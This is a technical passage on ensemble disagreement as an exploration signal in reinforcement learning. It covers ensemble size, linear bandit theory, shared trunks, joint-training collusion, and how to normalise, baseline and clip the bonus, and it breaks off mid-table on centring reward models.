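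Merk and colleagues also reset one network before each round of retraining, choosing the one that predicts the newest preferences worst. On a simulated drone flying continuous loops, resetting raised the average score over three runs from 154 to 382. The size of this gain is uncertain because scores varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 174 without resetting. On a simulated walking robot, resetting lowered the average slightly, from 829 to 815, and made the runs more consistent. Their experiments do not measure the separate contribution of the target-spread loss.

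## How many predictors, and how separate they must be

Priors and noisy targets set how far the members should differ on average, but an agent has only $K$ members and has to measure their spread from $K$ numbers. Suppose their predictions for an unvisited cell are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\tau$. The sum of their squared deviations from the mean, divided by $\tau^2$, then follows a chi-squared distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom, which has mean $K-1$ and variance $2(K-1)$. The measured variance therefore has a relative error of $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$, and taking the square root roughly halves it:

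$$\text{relative error of the disagreement} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{2(K-1)}}$$

| Members $K$ | Relative error | Average disagreement, as a share of $\tau$ | Chance that it is below half of $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.72 | 31% |
| 5 | 35% | 0.84 | 13% |
| 10 | 24% | 0.92 | 2% |
| 20 | 16% | 0.96 | under 0.1% |

The average disagreement falls short of $\tau$ because its formula divides by $K$ and measures deviations from the members' own mean. The shortfall depends on $K$ but is the same in every state, so a constant multiplier can correct it for a given $K$. Going from 5 members to 20 raises the signal by 14% if no other setting changes.

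A single multiplier can't remove the random error, because the error differs between states. An error of 35% hardly matters for telling a familiar cell from an unfamiliar one, since those differed by a factor of 29 in the earlier example. It matters more when an agent must choose between two unfamiliar cells. If two unrelated cells have the same true uncertainty, their estimates from five members will differ by a factor of two or more about 21% of the time, and from ten members about 5% of the time.

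If the robot's floor has a one-hot encoding, each cell gets its own prior values, and an ensemble of five will estimate less than half the true uncertainty in about 13% of unvisited cells. With a smooth prior, neighbouring cells have similar errors, so the ensemble can understate the uncertainty across a whole room before the robot has entered it. Waiting does little to help, because each member keeps its prior for the entire run. The mean prediction in an unvisited cell is also off, by about $\tau/\sqrt{K}$, which is $0.45\tau$ for five members and $0.22\tau$ for twenty.

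### Where the gains level off

Osband and colleagues varied the ensemble size on the chain task and recorded the largest grid each agent could solve within 50,000 episodes. Larger ensembles did better, but the effect tended to "plateau relatively early". One likely reason is that their agent needs only one member to overvalue a new cell. If each member does so with probability 1/4, the chance that none does is 24% for five members, 6% for ten and 0.3% for twenty, so adding more members barely lowers it further.

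The same pattern appeared at smaller ensemble sizes in a test outside reinforcement learning. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* (2026), an ensemble of four models generally estimated epistemic uncertainty about as well as one of ten on multiple-choice questions, while estimates of aleatoric uncertainty kept improving at larger sizes.

Based on the table, going from five reward predictors to ten seems worth the extra computation, because it cuts the chance of a badly understated cell from 13% to 2%. Going from ten to twenty doubles the computation again to remove most of the remaining 2%.

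### The theory for linear bandits

Mathematical results on ensemble size mostly concern the linear bandit. In this task each action is a list of $d$ numbers, its average reward is a weighted sum of those numbers with unknown weights, and no action affects later rounds. Regret is the total average reward an agent loses over $T$ rounds compared with always taking the best action. The average loss per round shrinks towards zero if regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$, but not if it grows in proportion to $T$.

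Ensemble sampling trains each member as in Lemma 3, with its own prior draw and stored noise. In every round it picks a member at random and takes the action for which that member predicts the highest reward. The benchmark, Thompson sampling from the exact posterior, has regret of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Lu and Van Roy claimed in 2017 that ensemble sampling comes close to Thompson sampling. With $A$ actions, their theorem asks for

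$$K \ge \frac{4A}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{4AT}{\epsilon^3}$$

members in order to lose, per round, at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the gap between the best and worst actions more than Thompson sampling loses. For 10 actions, 10,000 rounds and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is about 79,000 members, although Thompson sampling itself draws only 10,000 models in that time. The appeal of the result was that $K$ grows only with the logarithm of $T$.

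The proof turned out to be wrong. In *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling*, Qin, Wen and colleagues (2022) traced the mistake to its last step. That step takes the actions Thompson sampling would choose given the ensemble's history, and treats their regret as the regret of Thompson sampling running by itself, which would have produced a different history. The paper's own bound is rigorous, but it matches Thompson sampling only when the ensemble has about $AT/d$ members, which is 100,000 for 100 actions, 10 dimensions and 10,000 rounds.

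The analysis is difficult because the members are not independent of the data. Each member's noise influences which actions the agent takes, and those actions determine what all the members learn next. Janz, Litvak and Szepesvári (2023), in *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits*, overcame this difficulty and proved the first guarantee in which the ensemble does not have to grow in proportion to $T$. Their version of the algorithm also randomly flips the sign of the chosen member's perturbation. Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári (2026), in *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling*, removed the sign flips and reduced the regret to that of Thompson sampling.

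| Analysis | Members, up to a constant | Regret, ignoring logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and Van Roy, 2017 | $A\log T$ | Close to Thompson sampling (proof wrong) |
| Qin and colleagues, 2022 | $AT/d$ | $\sqrt{dT}$, averaged over the prior |
| Janz and colleagues, 2023 | $d\log T$ | $d^{5/2}\sqrt{T}$ |
| Janz and colleagues, 2026 | $d\log T$ | $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$ |
| Hwang and Oh, 2026 | $d\log d + d\log\log T$ | $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$ |

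The last row comes from Hwang and Oh (2026), in *Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles*. The proof by Janz and colleagues needs at least a tenth of the members to be optimistic in every direction throughout the run. Keeping the same members for all $T$ rounds makes this harder to guarantee and introduces the factor $\log T$. Hwang and Oh redraw the members' perturbations whenever the accumulated data have grown by a set factor, for example doubled in some direction, so the guarantee only has to hold between redraws. In a test with $d = 30$ and 10,000 rounds, their algorithm had about the same regret with 178 members as the older one with 553, and ran about 30% faster. Their ensemble size is close to the $d \log d$ that Lu and Van Roy conjectured in 2017.

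Ensembles can't be much smaller than this in the worst case. Janz and colleagues (2026) prove that with $d/2$ members or fewer, and any noise level, some linear bandits give the agent at least a 50% chance of losing at least a quarter of a reward unit per round forever. In their example, the agent can choose any vector of length up to 1 as its action. Before any data arrive, the action each member predicts is best points along that member's prior draw. The rewards then give information only about directions in the space spanned by the $K$ initial draws, so the agent never leaves that space. If it has half the dimensions or fewer, much of the best action can lie outside it.

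Five linear predictors differ in at most four directions of weight space, so their disagreement is exactly zero for any input perpendicular to all four. A randomly chosen input will almost never be perpendicular to them, but an agent that searches a continuous range of actions for high or low disagreement may well exploit this limitation. A robot that chooses among four moves has much less opportunity to do so.

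### What the theory implies for deep networks

These formulas are not a reliable way to choose an ensemble size for neural networks. A network has no obvious $d$. Setting it to the number of weights would require tens of thousands of members for a small reward predictor, but Osband and colleagues solved large chains with 20. The constants in the proofs are also very large. The 2026 theorem requires $2000\,d\log(T/\delta)$ members, where $\delta$ controls the probability of failure. For Hwang and Oh's test that would be about 1.1 million, and they dropped the factor of 2000 to get 553.

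A more basic reason for caution is that these proofs cover the linear case, where nobody needs an ensemble because a formula gives the posterior directly. Janz and colleagues made this point in 2023, and described linear bandits as a testing ground for algorithms that people use in more complicated settings. They expected their proof to extend to very wide networks, and Qin and colleagues expected the same of theirs, but the published theorems do not cover such networks. Hwang and Oh leave nonlinear rewards to future work.

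The required number of members probably still depends mainly on how many independent ways the predictions can vary, and only weakly on how long the agent runs. A reward that depends on a few features of the state should need fewer members than one that depends on hundreds. Janz and colleagues (2026) also note that increasing the noise takes no extra computation, while adding members does, so they recommend a small ensemble with more noise, provided the ensemble is large enough to cover the directions that matter.

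### Members that make the same mistakes

The calculations so far assume that the members are independent. Suppose instead that their errors have a common part, which accounts for a fraction $\rho$ of the error variance $\tau^2$. The common part cancels when we subtract the mean, so however many members there are, their measured variance cannot on average exceed

$$(1-\rho)\,\tau^2$$

If $\rho = 0.75$, the members disagree by half their true error, and 500 members would not do better than 20. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) makes the same point about networks that replace engineering simulations, where highly correlated members produce narrow uncertainty estimates even when their common prediction is wrong.

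The safest way to avoid errors that the predictors share is to train $K$ separate networks, which takes $K$ times the computation and memory. Training them in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the total computation. Each frozen prior needs less computation than a trained network, because the algorithm never computes gradients for the prior's weights and can calculate its output for a transition once, then store it with the transition's noise.

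The $K$ predictors can use fewer weights by sharing one network, called the trunk, which turns the input into features. Each predictor then has its own small output layer, called a head, which turns the features into a prediction. Suppose a reward predictor for the simulated cheetah takes 23 numbers as input, 17 for the state and six for the action, and has two hidden layers of 256 units. One such predictor has about 72,000 weights. Ten separate predictors have 722,000, while ten heads on one trunk have 74,500, 3% more than a single predictor.

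The disagreement among the heads can differ between two inputs only if the trunk gives those inputs different features. If the trunk gives a new room the same features as a familiar one, each head makes the same prediction for both rooms, so the heads disagree as little about the new room as about the familiar one.

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared five heads on a shared trunk with five independent networks in a learned model of a robot's movements. It measured overconfidence by dividing each ensemble's prediction error by its disagreement. At a horizon of 100 steps, the independent networks were about half as overconfident, and the share of true outcomes within one standard deviation of the prediction was about seven percentage points higher. Part of the improvement may have come from smaller errors rather than larger disagreement, since averaging five independent networks removes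 more noise than averaging five heads. The title refers to a wider finding that disagreement in this type of model can rank predictions correctly while being the wrong size.

Separate prior networks can repair some of the damage. Let each head have its own complete prior network that reads the raw input, and suppose the trunk confuses a new room with a familiar one where the reward is 0. Head $k$ has learned to output $-\beta p_k$ for the familiar room, and repeats that output for the new one. The sum in the new room is then

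$$\beta\,\big[p_k(\text{new}) - p_k(\text{familiar})\big]$$

which differs between members whenever the priors can tell the rooms apart. A prior that reads the trunk's features instead would cancel exactly and leave no disagreement. So if computation is short, it is better to share the trainable layers than the priors. Even then, the trunk has to represent enough detail for the heads to cancel $K$ different random functions on the data.

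### One loss for each member

Ensemble members should also not share a loss. The program should compute each member's squared error against its own target and then average the errors. It is easy to average the predictions first and compute one squared error, which is called joint training. The two differ by exactly the variance across members:

$$\Big(\bar r - r\Big)^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\big(\hat r_k - r\big)^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\big(\hat r_k - \bar r\big)^2$$

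The minus sign means that joint training encourages disagreement. If the reward is 1 and two members predict 3 and −1, their mean is 1 and the joint loss is zero, even though both members are wrong. Their disagreement is 2, and the loss would not reduce it however often the robot visits the cell. The gradient with respect to each member's prediction is also the same, proportional to $\bar r - r$, so if each prediction could move freely, the initial differences would never shrink. A robot that seeks disagreement would keep exploring cells it has visited thousands of times.

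*Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) shows that networks learn this shortcut in practice. Members shift their outputs in opposite directions so that the shifts cancel in the mean, a behaviour called learner collusion. This diversity does not generalise beyond the training data, so the ensembles predict worse. On ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark, five small networks reached 68.1% accuracy with separate losses and 62.7% with a joint loss. Separate losses gave higher accuracy for all eight architectures tested, by between 4 and 14 percentage points. These results concern accuracy, but the identity above implies that disagreement on the training data suffers at least as much.

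The mistake is hard to spot. Jeffares and colleagues describe a study that reported excellent results from joint training, but later work showed that its successful versions had unintentionally trained the members independently. Minimising the sum of the $K$ separate losses with one optimiser is harmless if the networks share no weights, because each network's gradient comes only from its own loss.

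### The curse of diversity

Members that choose actions can also worsen one another's performance through the data they collect. Lin and colleagues call this the curse of diversity. In the Atari experiments described earlier, individual members of a ten-member ensemble did worse than a single agent because each generated only a tenth of the data it learned from. The same happened in three of four simulated robot tasks with a different learning algorithm.

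Previous work largely missed the problem because it reported only how well the members performed when voting together. In most games where the voting ensemble beat a single agent, its individual members did much worse than that agent. Much of the ensemble's apparent advantage in those games therefore came from voting at test time rather than from better exploration. Lin and colleagues note that diverse exploration may still have benefits that the harder learning problem hides.

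Among the remedies the paper tested, a larger replay buffer helped in two of the simulated robot tasks but not consistently in four Atari games. Smaller ensembles and more shared layers made individual members better, but they also made the members vote alike, so voting helped less. The paper proposes keeping the members' policies separate and training each network to also predict the other members' value functions, which improves its internal features.

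Reward predictors largely avoid the curse because they do not choose actions (see the previous section). Data from another policy would still give them correct targets, since the reward that follows an action does not depend on which policy chose it. An agent that seeks disagreement among its predictors also goes where they are unreliable, so it collects the data that corrects them.

A version of the problem could still affect an agent with reward predictors if an engineer uses one policy to explore and trains a second policy, which never acts, on the same buffer to maximise the true reward. The second policy generates none of its own data, whereas the agent in Lin and colleagues' experiment generated 10%. The ensemble does not cause the problem in this case, and letting the second policy control some episodes should help.

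### Replacing the ensemble with one network

Random network distillation needs only one trained network, and adding outputs to it reduces its sampling error. By the equivalence that Zanger and colleagues proved for infinitely wide networks, each extra output reduces that error as much as an extra ensemble member would, with far less computation.

Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Similarity Distillation*, train a network to predict the ensemble variance itself. For infinitely wide networks with the corrected priors of Bobby He and colleagues, the variance at an input $x$ after training on inputs $X$ is

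$$\Theta(x,x) - \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,\Theta(X,x)$$

where $\Theta$ measures how similar two inputs are to the network. Computing the second term directly means inverting a matrix with a row for every training point, which is impractical for a large replay buffer. But the term is also exactly what a wide network would predict at $x$ if it had trained on the inputs $X$ with their similarities to $x$ as targets. Ordinary training can therefore replace the matrix inversion.

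Suppose the robot has visited one cell, and its similarity to a new cell is 0.61 on a scale where each cell's similarity to itself is 1. The network learns the target 0.61 at the visited cell and predicts $0.61 \times 0.61 = 0.37$ at the new cell. Subtracting this from 1 leaves a variance of 0.63, the same as the posterior variance in the earlier example with one visited cell.

Training a new network for every query would take at least as much computation as an ensemble, so the method trains one network $g(x,c)$ on many queries $c$ at once. The network learns to predict the similarity between $x$ and $c$, computed from the last-layer features of a random network. The queries can be other training inputs. The uncertainty at $x$ is then $\Theta(x,x) - g(x,x)$.

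Zanger and colleagues tested this on four datasets of small images, measuring how often the method gave an unfamiliar image a higher uncertainty than a familiar one. An ensemble of three networks scored 92.3% and one of 15 scored 94.0%, another sign that gains level off early. Random network distillation scored 94.4% and the new method 96.6%, or 98.2% when its queries included altered copies of the training images. They also added the method's uncertainty to the reward in three versions of a 3D maze where only the goal gives a reward. The new method was the only one to find the goal in all ten runs of every version. The comparison included an ensemble of value functions with priors, but not an ensemble of reward predictors.

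The exact result holds only for infinitely wide networks trained on a fixed dataset, with a single query known in advance. Learning many queries at once is an approximation, and a replay buffer is not fixed. Like the copying error, the signal does not depend on the task reward or its noise, and the formula gives zero variance at an input after a single visit.

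## Scaling and clipping the disagreement

Three numbers set the size of the bonus in an agent that adds disagreement to its reward, and the literature often confuses them. The prior scale $\beta$ sets how far apart the members start. The normaliser $\nu$ divides the disagreement to put it in units of reward. The coefficient $c$ sets how much weight the result has against the task reward. If $d(s,a)$ stands for the disagreement, to keep it apart from the noise level $\sigma$, the agent maximises

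$$r(s,a) + c\,\frac{d(s,a)}{\nu}$$

If the prior network's output has a standard deviation of 1 and the stored noise has $\sigma = 0.5$, the members disagree by about 1 in a cell the robot has never entered and by about 0.05 in a cell it has entered 100 times.

| Setting | Bonus, unvisited cell | Bonus, 100 visits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$, $c = 1$, $\nu = 1$ | 1.0 | 0.05 | 20 |
| $\beta$ doubled | 2.0 | 0.05 | 40 |
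| $c$ doubled | 2.0 | 0.10 | 20 |
| $\nu$ doubled | 0.5 | 0.025 | 20 |

Only $\beta$ changes how sharply the signal separates the unknown from the known, but it also scales the error in the mean prediction for an unvisited cell. Unlike raising $c$, raising $\beta$ therefore adds random errors to the reward if the agent maximises predicted rewards instead of observed ones.

The notation is also confusing. Diaz-Bone and colleagues write $\beta$ for the coefficient that this section calls $c$. Osband and colleagues use $\beta$ for both the prior scale and the multiplier of their visit-count bonus. On the same chain task, the best prior scale was 10 and the best multiplier was 0.1.

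### How large the prior should be

A prior scale of 10 looks enormous on the chain, where the best possible return is 0.99. But $\beta$ multiplies the output of a random network, which can be small. Suppose each prior has one hidden layer of 20 units and starting weights drawn by the same recipe as the trainable network's. The recipe makes weights smaller when a layer has more inputs, yet in an $N$ by $N$ grid only one of the $N^2$ inputs is 1 and the rest are 0. The standard deviation of the prior's output is then about

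$$\sqrt{20\cdot\frac12\cdot\frac{2}{N^2+20}\cdot\frac{2}{22}}$$

where the two fractions on the right are the variances of the weights in the two layers, and the factor of one half comes from the rectified linear units. This gives 0.12 for a 10 by 10 grid and 0.02 for a 60 by 60 grid. Multiplying by 10 gives 1.2 and 0.22, so the same $\beta$ produces very different amounts of disagreement. Both are far more than the 0.01 that an agent loses by moving right for a whole episode without reaching the reward.

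On the cartpole task, Osband and colleagues found that an agent with a small $\beta$ settled too early on keeping the cart still and scored zero. With a large $\beta$, the prior's influence took longer to fade. They predicted that these agents would eventually learn the task, but did not show it. They also varied $\beta$ on Montezuma's Revenge and again found that having a prior could be critical, though three seeds are too few to rank the scales closely.

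A large prior takes longer to remove because the trainable network has to cancel it more precisely, not because it needs much more data. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a prior network with unit variance, the exact posterior after a single visit has a standard deviation of 0.45 for $\beta = 1$ and 0.50 for $\beta = 10$. But if the trainable network cancels the prior to within 2%, the error left over is 0.02 for $\beta = 1$ and 0.2 for $\beta = 10$, and 0.2 is as much disagreement as a noisy dock should have after six visits. A large prior also makes more places look worth visiting, and the agent has to visit them before it settles on a policy.

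No single $\beta$ suits every task, because the right value depends on the size of the rewards, the network, the encoding of the state and what the ensemble predicts. A value function with $\gamma = 0.99$ can reach 100 times the size of one reward, so a $\beta$ that worked for value functions may be far too large for reward predictors.

An engineer can choose a starting value for $\beta$ before training by running the untrained priors on a batch of states and measuring the spread of their outputs. The product of $\beta$ and that spread should match the plausible spread of the reward. For a reward between 0 and 1 about which nothing else is known, a standard deviation of 0.29 is reasonable, as for the coin before any flips. If the stored noise is larger than this, the prior has to be larger too (see the section on noisy targets).

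### Dividing by a running standard deviation

The disagreement between reward predictors is already in units of reward, so the simplest choice is a fixed $\nu$, such as 1 or the range of possible rewards. The bonus then shrinks as the agent learns.

Many exploration methods can't use fixed units because their signals have no natural scale. Burda and colleagues note that the size of a prediction error varies greatly between environments and over time, so they divide it by a running estimate of a standard deviation. *Scheduled Intrinsic Drive* (2019) reports that multiplying an unnormalised bonus by 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 worked poorly because the size of the bonus changed during training.

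In *RLeXplore*, Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) compared normalisers for eight exploration bonuses, including the variance across an ensemble of models that predict the next state. They ran each combination with 10 random seeds on Super Mario Bros and on a grid game in which the agent needs a key to open a door. Almost all the bonuses needed some normalisation, and without it the agents failed to explore.

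In the Mario experiments the agents received only the bonus, with no task reward. Multiplying the bonus by a positive constant doesn't change which policy is best, so the failures must have come from training itself, for example from value targets too large or too small for the learning algorithm to handle well. If an agent uses fixed units, the engineer can avoid this problem by choosing units that make typical bonuses neither tiny nor huge.

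Dividing the disagreement by its running standard deviation can magnify noise late in training. Suppose that early in training a fifth of the robot's moves reach unfamiliar cells, where the disagreement is 0.41, and the rest reach cells where it is 0.05. The standard deviation is then 0.144. Later, when the whole floor is familiar, only noise remains, with a disagreement of 0.06 in half the cells and 0.04 in the other half, and the standard deviation falls to 0.01.

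| Stage | Cell | Disagreement | Divisor | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Unfamiliar | 0.41 | 0.144 | 2.8 |
| Early | Familiar | 0.05 | 0.144 | 0.35 |
| Late | Familiar, noisier | 0.06 | 0.01 | 6 |
| Late | Familiar, quieter | 0.04 | 0.01 | 4 |

The bonus for a cell the robot knows well is now twice what it was for an unexplored cell at the start, and the robot has a strong incentive to prefer one well-known cell to another. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a bonus that persists at well-understood states causes excessive exploration and can bias the final policy.

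A standard deviation computed over the whole run falls more slowly than a moving average, so it only delays the problem. A lower limit on the divisor removes it. With a limit of 0.1, the late bonuses in the table would be 0.6 and 0.4. An engineer can also stop updating the divisor after an initial period, which keeps it fixed at a value measured from data.

Papers also differ in which standard deviation they use. Burda and colleagues divide by the standard deviation of the discounted sum of bonuses, not of single bonuses. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the standard deviation of the sum is $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2} \approx 7$ times that of a single bonus if the bonuses at different steps are independent, and 100 times if they are perfectly correlated. A coefficient of 1 can therefore weight the bonus very differently in two papers. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and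 Neural Memory* (2026) lists published coefficients and finds them hard to compare for similar reasons. Apart from its own implementation, only one method on the list divides by a running standard deviation before applying the coefficient.

### Ranges, percentiles and the order of operations

Min-max normalising subtracts the lowest bonus and divides by the range, so the scaled bonuses lie between 0 and 1. Yuan and colleagues found it more robust than the running standard deviation in Super Mario Bros, where it improved most methods and made their results less variable. However, a single outlier can set the scale. With disagreements of 0.05, 0.4 and 3.0, for example, the 0.4 becomes 0.12, but it would become 1 without the 3.0.

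Outliers affect the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles less than they affect the standard deviation. Suppose that in a batch of 100 disagreements, 90 are 0.05, nine are 0.4 and one is 3.0. The single outlier triples the standard deviation, from 0.10 to 0.31, but the distance between the percentiles is 0.35 with or without it. However, if only four of the 100 moves reach new cells, both percentiles fall among the familiar cells and the divisor drops almost to zero. This normaliser therefore also needs a lower limit. So does min-max normalising, which would otherwise stretch the late disagreements of 0.04 and 0.06 to 0 and 1.

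Some algorithms also normalise the total reward, so the order of operations matters. *ExTra* (2026) analyses this for a method of training language models. The method generates a group of answers to one question, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of four answers are correct and receive a reward of 1 each, and one of the correct answers also earns a novelty bonus of 0.5.

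| Answer | No bonus | Bonus added before normalising | Bonus added after normalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and novel | 1.00 | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Correct | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Wrong | −1.00 | −0.96 | −1.00 |
| Wrong | −1.00 | −0.96 | −1.00 |

Adding the bonus first nearly halves the credit for the ordinary correct answer, even though that answer has not changed. Adding it afterwards leaves the task reward unchanged and gives the coefficient a stable meaning. *Count Counts* (2025), which also trains language models, standardises its bonus separately and multiplies it by a coefficient before adding it, so that the bonus doesn't outweigh the reward for a correct answer.

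### Subtracting what the noise leaves behind

At well-known states, noisy targets keep the ensemble members' predictions slightly apart, by $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ visits. A bonus that is the same everywhere does not show which states are novel. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) illustrates this by comparing a method that gives every step a bonus of 200 with one that distinguishes novel steps by giving them 1 and the rest 0.

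A constant bonus can still change what the agent does if its actions affect how long the episode lasts. Suppose every cell of the robot's floor has a leftover disagreement of 0.05 and $c = 0.5$, so each move earns 0.025. Entering the dock gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Staying away from the dock forever earns a discounted total of $0.025/(1-0.99) = 2.5$, so the best policy is never to dock.

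The remedy is to subtract a baseline $d_0$ and replace negative results with zero:

$$d'(s,a) = \max\big(d(s,a) - d_0,\ 0\big)$$

With $d_0 = 0.05$, the familiar cells get no bonus and an unfamiliar cell with a disagreement of 0.41 gets 0.36. The baseline also determines when a state's bonus ends, which happens after about $(\sigma/d_0)^2$ visits. With $\sigma = 0.5$, that is 100 visits for $d_0 = 0.05$ and 25 for $d_0 = 0.1$. The spread of five members is accurate only to within about a third, so the measured disagreement at a cell with 100 visits will often exceed 0.05. A baseline of 0.08 would remove most of this noise but end the bonus after about 39 visits.

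*BYOL-Explore* (2022) gives the agent a bonus equal to the error of a model that predicts features of future observations. It divides the error by a running standard deviation, then subtracts a running mean as a baseline and replaces negative results with zero, so the agent pursues only the larger errors. On ten Atari games that are hard to explore, the median score relative to a human player was 332 with this clipping and 181 without it. Clipping made little difference to whether the agent reached human level, or to its results on eight tasks in a simulated 3D world.

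A running mean is a poor baseline once only noise remains, because some states always lie above the mean. In the late stage of the example, dividing by 0.01 and then subtracting the mean would still give half the cells a bonus of 1. For reward predictors with a known $\sigma$, a fixed baseline avoids this problem.

### Clipping

Clipping puts an upper limit, the cap, on the bonus:

$$b(s,a) = \min\Big(c\,\frac{d(s,a)}{\nu},\ b_{\max}\Big)$$

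The table applies two caps to three disagreements, with $c = 0.5$ and $\nu = 1$.

| Disagreement | Before clipping | Cap of 1 | Cap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

If the program clipped the disagreement at 1 before multiplying by $c$, the last bonus would be 0.5 instead of 1.0, so readers need to know the order of the two steps to interpret a published cap.

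The cap prevents one extreme output from dominating learning. The output of a random network of rectified linear units grows roughly in proportion to its input, so a faulty sensor that reports 100 instead of 1 can make the members disagree by 30 or more. With $c = 0.5$, a disagreement of 30 gives a bonus of 15. The gradient of a squared error is proportional to the error, so this one transition contributes as much to the value function's gradient as 75 transitions with a bonus of 0.2. Training then spreads the effect to every state from which the robot can reach the faulty reading. A cap of 1 reduces the transition's contribution to that of five such transitions. Priors made of cosine waves have the same spread at every input, so they produce fewer extremes and need the cap less.

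Clipping removes the order among very novel states. With $c = 0.5$ and a cap of 1, disagreements of 3 and 8 get the same bonus. This hardly matters if the prior's spread is 1 and few disagreements exceed 2. With the same $c$, a cap of 0.1 takes effect at a disagreement of 0.2. If $\sigma = 0.5$, a cell then gets the full bonus until the robot has entered it about six times, so a cell with five visits gets the same bonus as one with none.

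A smooth curve can replace the sharp limit. *Venture* (2026), a method for robot policies built on vision-language models, converts each standardised signal, including novelty, into a strength between 0 and 1. The strength is one half at a threshold and reaches its limits one standard deviation either side of it. The method uses these strengths to set how much random noise the policy adds to its actions, not to set a reward.

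### Published settings

Few studies have tested an upper cap on a disagreement bonus or penalty, and agents that use such a term often work without a cap. Burda and colleagues clip the game's reward to between −1 and 1 but do not clip the bonus. *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Shu and colleagues, 2022) is the closest published work to a capped disagreement bonus. It fits three reward models to a simulated human teacher's choices between pairs of robot clips and uses the models' standard deviation as the bonus. A tanh function keeps each model's output between −1 and 1, so the standard deviation is at most 0.94. This is multiplied by a coefficient that starts at 0.05, so the bonus never exceeds 0.047.

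| Agent | Signal | Normaliser | Limit | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burda and colleagues | Copying error | Running standard deviation of summed bonuses | None | 1, with 2 for the task reward |
| *BYOL-Explore* | Prediction error | Running standard deviation of bonuses | Zero below the running mean, no cap | 0.1 on Atari, 0.01 in the 3D world |
| Liang and colleagues | Standard deviation of three reward models | None | Outputs between −1 and 1 | 0.05, shrinking over time |
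| Bierling and colleagues | Variance of predicted rewards | None described | None described | Constant, shrinking or adaptive |

The tanh also hides some disagreement. If two models' raw outputs are 3 and 8, their outputs after the tanh differ by only 0.005. Liang and colleagues did not test the effect of the tanh separately, and they tried only one starting value for the coefficient.

Researchers have tested clipping on other kinds of learned reward, with mixed results. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a small language model on school mathematics with five clipping ranges and without clipping. Accuracy ranged from 52% to 58% with no clear trend, and was 58% without clipping. In *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (2023), clipping one type of learned reward helped an agent discover about 23 more skills in one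 task but raised accuracy by at most 1.5% in two image tasks. In *ConfClip* (2025), which weights a language model's reward by the model's confidence, training without clipping collapsed within a few steps until the model gave only wrong answers. The paper attributes the collapse to the model being able to reduce its penalty for wrong answers by becoming less confident in them.

These results suggest that a cap matters most when an agent can produce extreme rewards through its own behaviour. An agent that seeks disagreement can do so by reaching inputs far outside its data, so a cap is probably worth having even though there is little direct evidence for it.

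### How much the bonus can add up to

A cap that looks small for one step can be large over a whole run. If the bonus never exceeds $b_{\max}$, its discounted total is at most

$$b_{\max} + \gamma b_{\max} + \gamma^2 b_{\max} + \dots = \frac{b_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

With a cap of 0.1 on each bonus and $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted total of the bonuses has an upper limit of 10, enough to outweigh a single immediate reward of 1. Even in an episode of 100 steps, the total can reach 6.3. To guarantee that it stays below 1, the cap would have to be below 0.01.

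The discounted total is usually well below the limit, because the bonus falls as the agent collects data. Suppose the bonus in one cell starts at 0.1 and falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$. A robot that stays there forever collects a discounted total of about 1.6, instead of the 10 it would collect if the bonus stayed at 0.1. That is still more than the reward at the dock, and the robot can collect more bonus in the 99 other cells. The total gets close to the limit when the bonus stops falling, for example because the networks memorise their noise or a shrinking divisor inflates the bonus.

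*Scheduled Intrinsic Drive* uses the same sum to set the balance between reward and bonus. It divides the bonus by a running standard deviation, keeps a running mean $m$ of the result and multiplies the task reward, which is 0 or 1, by

$$3\cdot\frac{m}{1-\gamma}$$

If the average normalised bonus is 0.5 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the task reward becomes 150, three times the discounted total an agent would expect from average bonuses. In the same search over settings, this procedure performed best for every bonus-based method the paper compared.

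Shrinking the coefficient over time also limits the total bonus. Liang and colleagues multiply it by $1-\rho$ at each update and tried $\rho$ values of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001, which halve the coefficient after about 700, 7,000 and 70,000 updates. Choosing $\rho$ requires guessing how long exploration will take, because a coefficient that shrinks too fast leaves the agent with almost no bonus before it has found the reward.

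An agent that uses uncertainty only to rank options does not need a coefficient or a cap. In Mhammedi and Cohan's tie-breaking rule, for example, multiplying every uncertainty by 100 would not change the agent's choices. Their method requires resetting the game to earlier states, which is possible in a simulator but usually not with a physical robot.

### Reward models need centring first

Reward models trained on comparisons have a problem that no normaliser or cap can fix. A common loss assumes that a person prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ with probability

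$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat r(A)-\hat r(B))}}$$

The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same constant to every output of a model does not change the loss. Each ensemble member ends up with its own arbitrary constant, and the standard deviation across members includes the spread of these constants.

| Member | Reward for $A$ | Reward for $B$ | Difference | $A$ after centring | $B$ after centring |
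|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
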